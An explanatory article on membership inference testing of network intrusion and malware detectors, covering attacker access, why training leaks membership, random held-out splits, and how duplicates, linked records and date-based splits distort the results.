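# Membership inference tests on intrusion and malware detectors

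## What the test asks and whose records are at stake

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to tell whether it was used to train a particular machine-learning model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the attack on classifiers of images, purchases and hospital stays. Developers now also run it on their own models to measure how much about the training data can be learned from them.

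Security products contain many such models. Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in traffic, and malware detectors look for malicious files. Both learn from records that often come from somebody's network or computer. Ayoubi, Blanc and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Benchmarking of Intrusion Detection Sytems*, judged that evaluations of intrusion detectors are often inadequate, particularly on resistance to privacy attacks, and added tests of that resistance to an evaluation tool called FREIDA. In a membership inference test, the trained detector under attack is called the target detector. A member is a record used to train it, and a non-member is a record that was not.

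### From records to verdicts

A learned intrusion detector usually works on flow records. A flow is a sequence of packets between two endpoints that share the same addresses, port numbers and protocol, and a flow record summarizes it in one row of numbers. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) proposed a standard row of 43 entries in NetFlow, a format that most routers and switches can produce. The row includes the addresses and ports, the bytes and packets sent each way, the duration, and the longest and shortest packet, all taken from packet headers rather than the content of the traffic. A later version (described in *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2025) adds start and end times in milliseconds and statistics on the gaps between packets, which make two flows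 less likely to produce the same row.

For training, each row also needs a label. Sarhan and colleagues labelled a flow as an attack if its addresses, ports and protocol matched an entry in a published list of the attacks in the traffic, and as benign otherwise. A training algorithm then builds a model whose outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They used Extra Trees, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The trained model gives each new, unlabelled row a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict of attack or benign.

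Malware detectors work the same way, but on files instead of flows. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes one that examines files without running them. Software reduces each file to 2,568 numbers that describe features such as its size, header fields, digital signature and the presence of strings that hint at what it does. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as benign if none does on a fresh scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. The researchers discarded everything in between. They trained the detector with LightGBM, an algorithm that adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting errors of the earlier trees.

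At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of benign test files, this detector caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. These rates measure how well it detects malware, and they are separate from the pair of rates that measure how well a membership inference attack identifies its training records.

### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, put the membership question in the form of a game with a coin, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, gave it a form close to the one that testers use. It runs as follows:

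1. The tester draws a set of records from some population and trains the target detector on them.
2. The tester flips a fair coin. On heads, the tester picks a member at random. On tails, the tester picks a non-member at random from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label, but not the result of the coin flip. The attacker may query the target detector, and usually also holds auxiliary data, meaning other records of the same kind.
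4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

Someone who guesses without using the detector will win half the time. If an attacker does reliably better over many rounds, the extra success must come from the detector, provided that nothing else separates members from non-members. Testers meet that condition by choosing at random which records to withhold from training.

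On tails, Yeom and colleagues let the tester draw from the whole population, so the record might by chance be a member, while Carlini and colleagues exclude members. Excluding members creates a flaw when records repeat. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of privacy attacks written as games, gives an example in which a single value makes up half the population. On a network, this might be a keep-alive message whose flow record never varies. A training set of any substantial size will almost certainly contain that record, so it will almost never be drawn as a non-member. An attacker who calls it a member and every other record a non-member wins about three rounds in four without querying the detector.

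Membership inference is easy to confuse with model inversion and model extraction. Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer hidden features of an input, or features typical of a class, but does not establish whether a given record was in the training data. Model extraction uses queries to copy the model.

### What the attacker may see

An attacker has the least to work with when a detector returns only its verdict, as some email spam filters do, according to Salem and colleagues. Many membership attacks need scores and fail without them. However, *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2021) studies attacks that use only the predicted label, so withholding the score does not by itself guarantee protection.

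Scores reveal more about membership than verdicts alone. Two files may both get the verdict "malicious", one with a score of 0.97 and the other with 0.71, and that difference can help an attacker tell members from non-members. A detector with two classes still reveals less than a classifier with a hundred, because its probabilities for "malicious" and "benign" add up to one, so the attacker in effect receives a single number.

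An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can do everything a querying attacker can and also inspect the model's internal workings. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) lists the loss on a record and its gradients among the extra information available for an attack. The loss measures how wrong the model is about the record, and the gradients measure how the loss would change with small changes in the weights. In intermediate cases, the attacker knows the type of model and some training settings but not the weights.

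The access an attacker can realistically get depends on where the detector runs. In 2018 Microsoft described its antivirus product as a stack of models, with lightweight ones on the user's computer and others in the cloud. Anyone who installs such a product has a copy of the lightweight models, and a skilled attacker may be able to extract their weights. The cloud models return only answers. An outsider facing an intrusion detector inside a company's network may see even less, perhaps only whether a connection went through. Successful model extraction can give an attacker who could only send queries something close to full access. A developer testing a detector has every kind of access and must decide which attacker to imitate.

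### Why training leaves a trace

Training reduces the loss on the training records. When the detector assigns a malicious file probability *p* of being malicious, the usual loss is −log *p*. Suppose the detector gives a file 0.99 after training on it, but would have given it 0.80 without training on it. The verdict is "malicious" either way, but the loss is 0.01 with training on the file and 0.22 without, so an attacker who can see scores has some evidence of whether the file was in the training set.

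Overfitting is this effect on average. Yeom and colleagues measure it as the expected loss on fresh records from the population minus the expected loss on the training records. They proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible. They also proved that it is not necessary, by constructing a tampered training algorithm whose models generalise almost as well as ordinary ones but reveal exactly which records were members.

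That construction needs a saboteur, but the attack in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) does not. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues used only queries to attack models that were not overfitted, and still identified individual records with high precision. This is possible because a model can memorise a few records even if it treats nearly all members and non-members alike and so shows almost no average gap between them. A model has memorised a record to the extent that its output on that record depends on the record having been in the training set.

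In the EMBER2024 malware dataset, 12 families have more than 10,000 files each, while 3,124 families have five or fewer. A training algorithm can learn the large families as general patterns. For a file with no relatives, fitting that one file may be the only way to get its label right, and the model's score for it will then depend heavily on whether it was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that a model may need some of this memorisation to reach its best accuracy, in which case a developer cannot remove it without losing accuracy.

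Early experiments by Shokri and colleagues give a rough idea of how the number of classes affects the attack. They attacked models that sorted shoppers into groups, using equal numbers of members and non-members, so a random guess of "member" would be right half the time. Against a model with 100 groups, which was 99.9% accurate on its training data and 65.9% accurate on new data, the attack's "member" guesses were right 93.5% of the time. Against a model with two groups, which was 99.9% accurate on its training data and 98.4% accurate on new data, they were right 50.5% of the time. A detector with two classes and a small accuracy gap looks more like the two-group model. But these are averages from the first generation of attacks. Carlini and colleagues later built an attack that finds about ten times as many members as earlier methods at very low false-positive rates, so the old figures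 don't justify skipping the test.

### What membership can reveal

Salem and colleagues observe that the harm from a successful attack depends on how sensitive the training data is, and is the same whether the attacker had query access or the model's weights. In the standard example, a model is trained on patients with a certain disease, so learning that someone's record is in the training set reveals their diagnosis. For detectors, the harm depends on what an outsider who already has a record would learn from its presence in the training set.

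For traffic records, the sensitive fact is usually that a certain host or organisation contributed them. Ghanmi and Wüstrich, in *Extracting Information from Machine Learning Models*, suggest that membership inference on an intrusion detector could expose which services a network uses most, which machines run them and how the network is laid out. They ran no experiment, and these facts would be hard to learn this way. To confirm that a particular machine is a name server, an attacker would have to guess one of its flow records, including byte counts and duration, and then test the guess. The ranking of services by use is a statistical property of the whole training set, and learning it requires a different attack, property inference.

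Jin, Hè and Apostolaki (2025), in *Assessing User Privacy Leakage in Synthetic Packet Traces*, give a more plausible account of what is worth knowing. They study models that generate artificial traffic, but their argument also applies to detectors. They argue that a single flow is seldom sensitive and that an attacker is unlikely to have the exact flow, so what matters is whether a given source, such as a user, a server or an application, supplied any of the training traffic. A customer who suspects her internet provider of training on her data could record her own traffic and test the model for its patterns. A rival firm could generate traffic from a certain application to find out whether a company runs it in-house.

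Membership tests can give different results for single flows than for users. An earlier test of the traffic generator DoppelGANger found that guesses about single flows were close to random, but Jin and colleagues found that NetShare, a generalisation of the same design, can leak at the level of users. Detectors return a score rather than traffic, so any leak from them may differ in size, but finding no leak for single flows does not rule out one for the hosts behind them. *Understanding Privacy and Quality Tradeoffs in Synthetic Network Data* (Chu, MacMillan and colleagues, 2026) adds that operators have legal reasons to care, since some traffic data falls under export controls and membership could show which traces a company had used.

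Files raise a different worry, because vendors collect them from customers. Large security companies gather malware through their deployed products and exchange files with one another, as Joyce and colleagues describe. Microsoft's antivirus program sends a sample of a suspicious file to the cloud for analysis, according to the company's documentation. On Macs, the program asks for consent first if the sample probably contains personal information, according to Microsoft's privacy page. A harmless file can also look suspicious, such as a program that a company wrote for its own use. A former employee with a copy could then test whether the detector was trained on it. A positive result would suggest that the file had left the company, but a negative result would prove little, because vendors don't necessarily train on everything they collect. *Don't Trust Us* (Massidda, Soi and Giacinto, 2026)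 counts membership inference among the risks that remain even for Android malware detectors that look only at an app's code, not its user's behaviour.

Malware authors also have a reason to test whether a file was in a detector's training data. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, includes searching security vendors' data for traces of one's own operations. One group, Contagious Interview, registered accounts with threat intelligence services to check for reports on its infrastructure. MITRE's entry does not mention membership inference, but the attack would serve the same purpose. From a "malicious" verdict alone, a malware author can't tell whether the vendor has the file or the detector has only recognised its similarity to related malware. Confirming that the file was in the training data would settle this, and the author would know to stop using that sample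 and perhaps the servers it contacts.

In other cases, the training records are already public. EMBER2024 comes with a published hash, a digital fingerprint, for each of its 3.2 million files, so if a developer announces that a detector was trained on it, anyone can look up a file without an attack. Revealing membership is also harmless for much of the public data used to train intrusion detectors. Sarhan and colleagues explain that privacy and security concerns make labelled traffic from real networks hard to obtain, so researchers generate their own on test networks, where scripts simulate the users. Membership could still matter a little if a vendor doesn't disclose its sources, because Chu and colleagues count the choice of training data as a business secret, but it would expose no customer. Testers still use these public datasets because a training method that leaks on them may well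 leak on private records too.

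## How to withhold a random sample from training

In the membership game, the tester must know for certain whether each record was used in training. A developer can arrange this by randomly choosing records to withhold before training begins. This takes only a few lines of code, but mistakes are hard to repair once the detector has been trained.

### The split, step by step

1. Collect the labelled records in one pool and remove exact duplicates, which could otherwise land on both sides of the split. Suppose that 100,000 records remain.
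2. Shuffle the pool, and save the random seed so that others can repeat the split.
3. Cut the shuffled pool into three parts. The first 40,000 records are the detector's training set. The next 40,000 go to the attacker as auxiliary data. The last 20,000 are the evaluation non-members, which neither the detector nor the attacker sees in advance.
4. Train the target detector on its 40,000 records and make no further changes to it.
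5. Draw 20,000 records at random from the training set as the evaluation members.
6. Build the attack from the auxiliary data. Then run it on the 40,000 evaluation records without revealing which are members, and compare its answers with the truth.

The held-out sample is the 60,000 records that stay out of training. On an evaluation set of 40,000 records, half members and half non-members, guessing would score between 49.5% and 50.5% in about 95 tests out of 100, so a score of 52% is unlikely to be luck.

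The number of non-members also limits how low an attack false positive rate the test can measure. This rate is the share of non-members that the attack labels as members. With 20,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means 20 mistakes, which is enough to count. A rate of 0.001%, which some studies report, would mean 0.2 mistakes, so a sample of this size is too small to measure it.

*ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses different proportions, cutting each dataset into four equal parts: members and non-members for the target model, and members and non-members for a shadow model, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) uses a similar layout for models that look for security flaws in code. With equal parts, the shadow model gets as many training records as the target. In the 40/40/20 split,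 an attacker who divides the auxiliary data in half can train a shadow model on only 20,000 records. A model trained on less data usually overfits more, so it will imitate the target less exactly.

The detector in the example trains on 40% of the pool, whereas a finished product would normally train on nearly all of it. The test therefore measures how much a training method leaks with a given amount of data, and the product may well leak less. To test the product itself, a vendor can hold back a small random share of the real data, say 5%, and divide it between the attacker and the evaluation. This should reduce the detector's accuracy only slightly, but it leaves less data for building the attack.

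### Two jobs for the withheld records

The shuffle doesn't depend on what the records contain, so the evaluation members and non-members come from the same networks, months and malware families in nearly the same proportions. If half the pool is malicious, the share of malicious records will typically differ between the two groups by about half a percentage point. If the detector's outputs then differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from training.

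Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, found that the loss of 20 image classifiers fell during training for both members and non-members, but faster for members.

Without random assignment, an attack can succeed for reasons unrelated to training. In *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups*, van Dartel, Damie and Hahn (2025) attacked models that predict heart disease, using records from four hospitals. When members and non-members came from the same hospital, the attack was right 47.75% of the time, no better than guessing. When they took the non-members from a hospital that had supplied neither the training data nor the attacker's data, accuracy rose to 91.23%, because the attack only had to recognise the hospital, not the individual patients.

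In *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that generate artificial traffic, and their test has a similar weakness. They grouped captured traffic by label, such as the type of device or service, and set aside all the traffic under two labels as non-members. They trained the generator on half of the remaining captures and kept the other half as auxiliary data. When building the attack, they used the auxiliary data as examples of members, although the generator had never trained on it. Their attack found up to 88% of members at a false positive rate of at most 1%. An attack that had only learned to tell one kind of traffic from another could also score well in this design, so the figure is not a reliable measure of memorisation.

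The auxiliary data give the attacker records that resemble the training data but are not part of it. They must also be separate from the evaluation records, because an attacker who had practised on the 20,000 evaluation non-members could recognise them without learning anything from the detector.

The same rule applies to the attack's threshold. An attack gives higher scores to records that look more likely to be members, and calls a record a member if its score exceeds the threshold. Many published tests set the threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, which an outsider could not do. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) instead set it using only the attacker's models and data. In one experiment, on image classifiers trained with several measures against overfitting, they aimed for a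 false positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely from model to model. Setting the threshold on the evaluation records would have hidden this error.

### How realistic is this attacker?

Treating the attacker in this test as realistic assumes that outsiders can gather similar traffic or malware, that they do not have the training set, and that a random held-out sample fairly represents the data they do have.

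Shokri and colleagues described an attacker who has drawn records independently from the same population as the training data. Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery*, assumed a similar attacker for malware. They were studying evasion rather than membership, but had to decide what data an attacker would have. They trained the victim's detector on the 599,718 files in the training portion of EMBER-2018, a public malware dataset, and gave the attacker the 199,800 files in the test portion. They argued that a real attacker would lack the victim's training files and would probably have fewer files of any kind.

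Outsiders can plausibly gather similar malware, since samples circulate among security companies and in public collections. Harmless files are harder to match if the vendor collected them from customers' computers. Network traffic is harder still to match, because an outsider can record traffic on their own network, but a random sample from the company's pool reflects the company's own servers, software and daily routines. That sample may match the training data more closely than anything an outsider could gather, so the test may overstate what outsiders can do.

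Testing against an attacker who knows the training process and the data distribution can still be useful to a developer. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, concede that such an attacker may not be realistic everywhere, but argue that the test gives an upper bound on the risk. The bound covers attackers with the same kind of access and worse data, but not someone who already has part of the training set.

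Some attackers have part of the training set, though one who had all of it would not need to infer membership. An employee may have helped to collect the records, and an intruder who breaks into a network sensor may find stored flows that were used in training. In *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) distinguish three levels of knowledge about the training data. The attacker has only public information at the lowest level, statistics specific to the target's data at the middle level, and a noisy copy or leaked portion of the training set at the highest. They also examine insiders who take part in training a shared model and attack the other participants.

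The test also assumes that the attacker already has the exact record in question, and random splitting doesn't make that assumption more plausible. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that an attack is contrived if it assumes too much or too specific knowledge. By that standard, the former employee with a copy of an in-house program is a plausible attacker, but someone asking about a stranger's network flow probably is not.

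Jebreel and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are weak privacy threats under realistic conditions. Even if they are right, a random split is still useful to a developer comparing two training methods. The comparison requires non-members that differ from members only by chance, and the split provides them whether or not a real attacker could obtain the auxiliary data.

### Changing what the attacker has

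A tester can run the same evaluation with different auxiliary data to imitate different attackers. In the worked example, three versions would look like this:

| Auxiliary data | Attacker it imitates | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records from the same source | A very well-informed outsider | Give the attacker the 40,000 withheld records |
| Some known members | An insider, or a thief with a sensor's stored data | Add 2,000 training records, marked as members, and exclude them from the evaluation |
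| Records from another network or collection | A typical outsider | Replace the 40,000 records with data from elsewhere, but leave the evaluation records unchanged |

Without the exclusion in the second row, the attacker would get credit for recognising records that the tester had already identified as members. In the third row, only the attacker's data should change. Taking the non-members from another network as well would repeat the mistake in the hospital example.

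Overlap between the attacker's data and the training set seems to matter little if the attacker doesn't know which records are shared. Shokri and colleagues expected overlap to help the attacker and regarded no overlap as the worst case. Carlini and colleagues later tested this on a collection of images. They trained the shadow models either on samples from the whole collection, which included the target's training images, or on images the target had not been trained on. The attack worked equally well in both cases.

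Attacks are usually weaker when the attacker's data come from a different source than the target's. In the same experiment, Carlini and colleagues found fewer members at low false positive rates when the attacker's images came from a different source. van Dartel and colleagues saw a similar effect in records of about 650 pupils at two Portuguese schools. The attack was right 57.11% of the time when they mixed the schools at random, and 50.30% when the target had one school's records and the attacker had the other's. On the hospital data, accuracy was close to 50% whether or not the attacker had matching data, so we can conclude little from that comparison.

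*ML-Leaks* appears to contradict this. Its attacker trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts and used it to attack an image classifier. 94% of the attack's "member" guesses were correct, compared with 95% when the shadow model was trained on matching images. But that classifier labelled only about 22% of new images correctly, and overfitting this severe is easy to detect with almost any data. A detector that works well on new records is harder to attack, and poorly matched data is likely to weaken the attack more.

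Knowing actual members can help an attacker a great deal. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case of an attacker who knows every training record except the one in question. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a model trained on the record than to a model trained without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The extra knowledge raised the average AUC from 0.601 to 0.792. An attacker who has stolen a few thousand flows knows far less, so the gain would presumably be smaller.

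### When an ordinary test set will do

Most developers already have a test set for measuring how well the detector catches attacks. It can supply the evaluation non-members if the developer drew it at random from the same pool as the training set and never used it to make decisions about the detector.

Security test sets often fail the first condition by design. To see how a detector will cope with new threats, a developer may test it on later traffic or on malware families absent from training. That is a sensible way to measure detection, but in a membership test the attack might succeed by telling old records from new ones.

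The second condition excludes records that the developer used for tuning. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a detector and keeps the one that does best on the test set. The detector was not trained on the test records, but the developer used them to choose it, so it will tend to do a little better on them than on fresh records. If they serve as non-members, they will look slightly too much like members, and the membership inference test may understate the leak.

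This effect can be especially strong in a defence by Li and colleagues, which penalises the model during training if its outputs on the training records differ too much from its outputs on a separate validation set. The validation records are not members in the usual sense, but the method deliberately makes the model's outputs on the two sets similar. Using the validation records as non-members would make the defence look better than it is, so a fair test needs records that the defence did not use.

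*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) splits data from 100 people into four separate groups, with 20 people for training, 20 for validation to decide when to stop training, 20 for the test set and 40 for the attacker. The evaluation uses only the people in the training and test sets. In the worked example, the developer could set aside 4,000 of the detector's 40,000 records for tuning and fit the detector to the other 36,000. The evaluation should then draw its members from those 36,000 and exclude the tuning records.

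### One split, many splits or one record

A single split gives only one result, but reshuffling the pool and repeating the whole procedure, say 20 times, shows how much the result varies by chance. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained 256 models for each experiment, each on about half of the dataset, and used each model once as the target. In the experiment with measures against overfitting, at a false positive rate of 0.001%, the attack found 0.25% of members on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points. A tester with only one model could easily have measured a rate close to zero or nearly twice the average.

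Repeated splits also let the tester compare results for the same record when it is a member and when it is not. Some records are easy to classify even for a detector that never trained on them, and with a single split the tester can mistake that ease for a sign of membership. Carlini and colleagues arranged the splits so that every record was in exactly half of the shadow models' training sets.

Even a large experiment may not reliably identify which records are at risk. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues ran their experiment 12 times with the same settings but different random seeds, and listed the records that the attack flagged at the 0.001% rate. Any two lists shared about half of their combined records. Across all 12 runs, the attack flagged 4,833 different records at least once, but only 367 (7.6%) every time. Ranking the records by how strongly the scores separated members from non-members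 gave steadier results. On average, two runs shared 330 of their top 500 records. A developer who wants to protect the most exposed records should therefore choose a generous number from the top of a ranking rather than rely on one list of flagged records.

Averaging over many splits can be misleading for a single record, because its risk depends on the rest of the training set. Suppose a malware family has five files in the pool of 100,000. If one of them lands in the detector's training set, there is a 13% chance that none of the other four does. In those splits, the detector has no other files from the family to learn from and may have to memorise the one it has. The file stands out less in the other splits, so the average understates its risk when it is the only member of its family in the training set.

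Guépin and colleagues propose a test that keeps the actual training set fixed. The tester trains half the models on that set and the other half on the same set with the record being tested swapped for another. Apart from the swap, the models differ only in their random starting weights. The tester then measures how well an attack can tell the two groups of models apart.

They compared this with the usual averaging and called a record high-risk if the AUC exceeded 0.8 on the fixed training set. For an image classifier with 10,000 training images, averaging rated 40% of the high-risk records as low-risk. For a small network that predicted income from 2,000 census records, averaging missed all the high-risk records. The researchers suspect that larger training sets reduce the problem, because a record that is unusual in one large sample will probably be unusual in the next. If so, the problem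 may be smaller for a detector with 40,000 training records.

The method needs some randomness in training. A decision-tree detector trained without random sampling of rows or features may come out identical every time, and the tester would then get a single yes-or-no answer for the record instead of a rate. The method also takes many training runs. With 256 models per record, half of which the tester can reuse across records, checking 100 records would take 12,928 runs. That makes it better suited to a few records of special concern, such as one customer's files, than to a whole training set.

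## When a random split misleads: duplicates, linked records and time

A random split gives a fair test only if the records are independent of one another and come from the same pool. Security data often don't meet these conditions. Identical flows can end up on both sides of the split, and so can flows from one attack or files from one malware family. Many security datasets also come already divided by date rather than at random.

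### Identical records on both sides

Network traffic often contains duplicate records. A port scan can produce thousands of flows with the same sizes and flags, and their rows may become identical once the developer drops addresses, ports and timestamps. KDD Cup 99, a set of simulated connections that researchers long used to compare intrusion detectors, is an extreme case. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found that removing duplicates shrank its training set by 78%, cutting attack records by 93% and normal records by 16%.

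CIC-IDS2017, a newer and widely used dataset, covers five days of generated traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found that 384,746 of the 2,099,971 flows in an improved release (18.3%) were exact duplicates. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, counted the same flows by type with duplicates included. Comparing the two papers' counts shows that removing duplicates cut port scans and infiltration from 230,869 flows to 7,731 and benign traffic by about 10%, but left the other attack types unchanged.

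A detector normally gives identical rows identical outputs, so an attack cannot tell a non-member from its twin in the training set. Suppose that, on unique records, an attack labels 60% of members and 20% of non-members as members. Its advantage, the difference between these two rates, is 0.40. Now suppose that 40% of the non-members have exact twins in training. The attack will label 60% of those as members too, so the measured attack false positive rate becomes

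0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.36.

The advantage falls to 0.24, although the detector leaks as much as before. In general, if a share *t* of the non-members have twins, the measured advantage is (1 − *t*) times the true one. This assumes the attack works equally well on repeated and unique members, which may not hold if the detector fits repeated rows more closely.

For port scans, *t* could be close to 1. Each distinct row in the CIC-IDS2017 group above appears about 30 times on average. If every row appeared 30 times and 40% of flows went into training, the chance that none of a flow's 29 duplicates was in the training set would be less than one in a million. The test would then find almost no leak on port scans, however much the detector had memorised.

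A tester can check for duplicates across the split by hashing every row exactly as the detector receives it, then counting how many evaluation non-members share a hash with a training record. Hashing the raw captures would miss most duplicates because their timestamps differ. The count should be separate for each type of traffic, since the overall rate can be 18% even when the rate among port scans is 97%.

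The simplest repair is to remove duplicates before splitting. Deleting only the non-members that duplicate a member introduces a new bias. If a tester split the KDD training records in half, about 80% of the members would be attacks. After this deletion, attacks would make up less than 30% of the remaining non-members, because most attack records in that half duplicate a member. Anyone could then get an advantage of about 0.5 by calling every attack record a member, without querying the detector.

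Removing duplicates also changes what the detector learns. *Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-based Cyber Intrusion Detection* (2021) notes that repeats in the training data can reflect how often an attack really occurs. If the final detector will be trained on repeats, the tester can keep them but put all copies of a row on the same side of the split, then count each distinct row once in the evaluation. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors that adapt to changing traffic, uses a similar rule as a check, so that no identical rows appear in both its training and evaluation data.

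Finding near-copies of malware requires a looser comparison than matching hashes, because changing a single byte gives a file a new hash. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues used TLSH, a digest that stays similar when files are similar. They discarded a file if its TLSH distance from one already chosen that week was 30 or less. Near-copies from different weeks could therefore both enter the dataset, including among its 256,256 Android apps. The dataset includes the TLSH digests, so a tester who pools several weeks can compare files across all of them.

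### Records that belong together

Flows from one attack session can be nearly identical even after exact duplicates are removed. When Zaro split the cleaned flows at random, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from known families. Zaro treats these figures as a ceiling because flows from the same session were on both sides of the split.

Campos compared random splits with splits that held out whole attack campaigns. On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.997 with a random split and 0.596 with campaigns held out. Shared sessions explain only part of the drop. Some held-out campaigns used tools that were absent from training. Errors in the dataset also contributed, since the best score with campaigns held out was 0.949 on the corrected release.

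When a random split puts linked flows in both the training and test sets, the detector looks better at detection but tends to look less leaky in a membership test. This is because a non-member gets nearly the same output as the training flows from its session. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the tester wants to know if a particular flow was used in training or if any traffic from its source was. Suppose a laptop produced 1,000 flows and 400 of them went into training. An attack that labels the other 600 as members is wrong about each of those flows, but it is right all 600 times if the question is whether the laptop's traffic was used.

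The tester therefore has to choose a unit of privacy before splitting the data, and then assign whole units to one side or the other at random:

| Question | Unit | What must stay on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Was this exact flow or file used? | Record | All copies of the record |
| Was any traffic from this attack used? | Session or campaign | All flows from the session or campaign |
| Did this computer or customer supply data? | Host or customer | Everything collected from it |
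| Did training include any malware of this family? | Family | All files in the family |

A malware author who wants to know whether a particular sample was in the training set needs a test that splits the data by file, even though files from the same family will land on both sides. If the data were split by family, all the non-members would come from families missing from the training set, so an attack could succeed by spotting unfamiliar malware. In EMBER2024, 12 families account for 34% of the malicious files. A file from one of them may have thousands of relatives in training, so its own presence may hardly affect its score, and a finding of little leakage for such files is valid.

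Ordinary detection results may already reveal much about whether a whole attack family was in the training data. Zaro retrained detectors with one attack family left out at a time. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, detected nearly all flows from families it had trained on but only 40% on average from families it had not. An attacker who sees the detector miss a family therefore has some evidence that the family was missing from training. Reducing this leak would require better detection of new attacks rather than less memorisation.

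Splitting by larger units leaves fewer independent cases. If the 40,000 evaluation records came from only 100 hosts, and an attack was either right about all of a host's records or wrong about all of them, guessing could score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, instead of staying within half a percentage point of 50%. The tester should calculate the uncertainty from the number of hosts rather than the number of records.

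Some public datasets contain too few campaigns to split by campaign. By Campos's count, the corrected CIC-IDS2017 has one botnet campaign and one distributed denial-of-service campaign. Splitting it by campaign would put all the botnet traffic on one side, so an attack could succeed just by recognising botnet traffic. Repeating the split wouldn't fix this, because there would still be only one botnet campaign. When a dataset lacked campaign labels, Campos sometimes grouped flows by day, which keeps related flows together but can leave only a few groups to split.

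### Testing for a source

Jin and colleagues built an attack called TraceBleed to test for a source, such as a user or server, in the training data of models that generate artificial traffic. The attacker needs a reference trace, meaning a recording of traffic from the source, but it can come from a different time and place than the training data. The attack then works as follows:

1. Cut each source's traffic into overlapping time windows, and describe each packet by its length and the gap before it.
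2. Train a neural network to turn each window into a list of numbers, so that windows from the same source get similar lists and windows from different sources get different ones.
3. Use part of the reference trace to set a threshold for how close two windows must be to count as a match.
4. Compare the source's windows with the generated traffic, and count the matches.
5. Answer "in" or "out" if a statistical test gives enough confidence, and otherwise "unsure".

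The attacker never needs a flow from the training set. Chu and colleagues treat this as a separate question from ordinary membership inference. It also differs from linkability, which Tran and colleagues define as whether two records came from the same source. The choice of what counts as one record also affects differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one training record can change the result. Jin and colleagues note that if each record is a flow, patterns across a user's many flows can still leak.

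TraceBleed would not work unchanged on a detector, which returns scores instead of traffic. A tester can instead query the detector with many flows from one host and average the attack's membership scores. If being in the training set raised a flow's membership score by 0.05 standard deviations, an attack on one flow would be right about 51% of the time, and an attack that averaged 1,000 independent flows about 79%. The real gain would be smaller, because flows from one host are not independent and hosts differ for reasons unrelated to training. Withholding a random set of hosts from training and comparing their averages with those of the training hosts would show how much of the gain remains.

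Membership tests on sources can be much smaller than they look. Jin and colleagues generally used more than a million packets, but their three real traces contained only 45, 62 and 217 testable sources. They also split each trace by time rather than at random, using the first 90% as the attacker's reference and the last 10% as training data. A source counted as "in" if it appeared in both parts and "out" if it appeared only in the first. Busy, long-lived sources are more likely to appear in both, so an attacker might beat chance from a source's activity alone. Comparing TraceBleed with random guessing does not rule this out.

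### Old members and new non-members

Developers often measure detection on later data, because a random split would let the detector learn from sessions and malware that a deployed detector would not have seen yet. The two methods can give noticeably different results even within a week. Zaro trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. One neural network caught 96.2% of known attacks, compared with 99.9% under a random split.

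A split by date is a flaw in a membership test, because every member is older than every non-member. Joyce and colleagues put the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024 in the training set and the last 12 in the test set. For Windows programs, the features include the date of the file's most recent signing certificate. If that date is later than 21 September 2024, when the training period ended, an attacker can tell without querying the detector that the file is almost certainly a non-member. Other files contain less direct clues. For example, 75 malware families have at least ten files each in the test set but none in the training set.

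Dropping the dates would not solve the problem, because the detector's outputs also change with time. In the split by date, Zaro set the threshold so that 1% of earlier benign flows would raise false alarms, but 1.4% to 1.6% of later benign flows did. The detectors had not been fitted to either group, so membership cannot explain the increase. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) shows the same problem in a simulation, where shifting the average of the non-members' data made the attack look stronger even though the members and the training data stayed the same.

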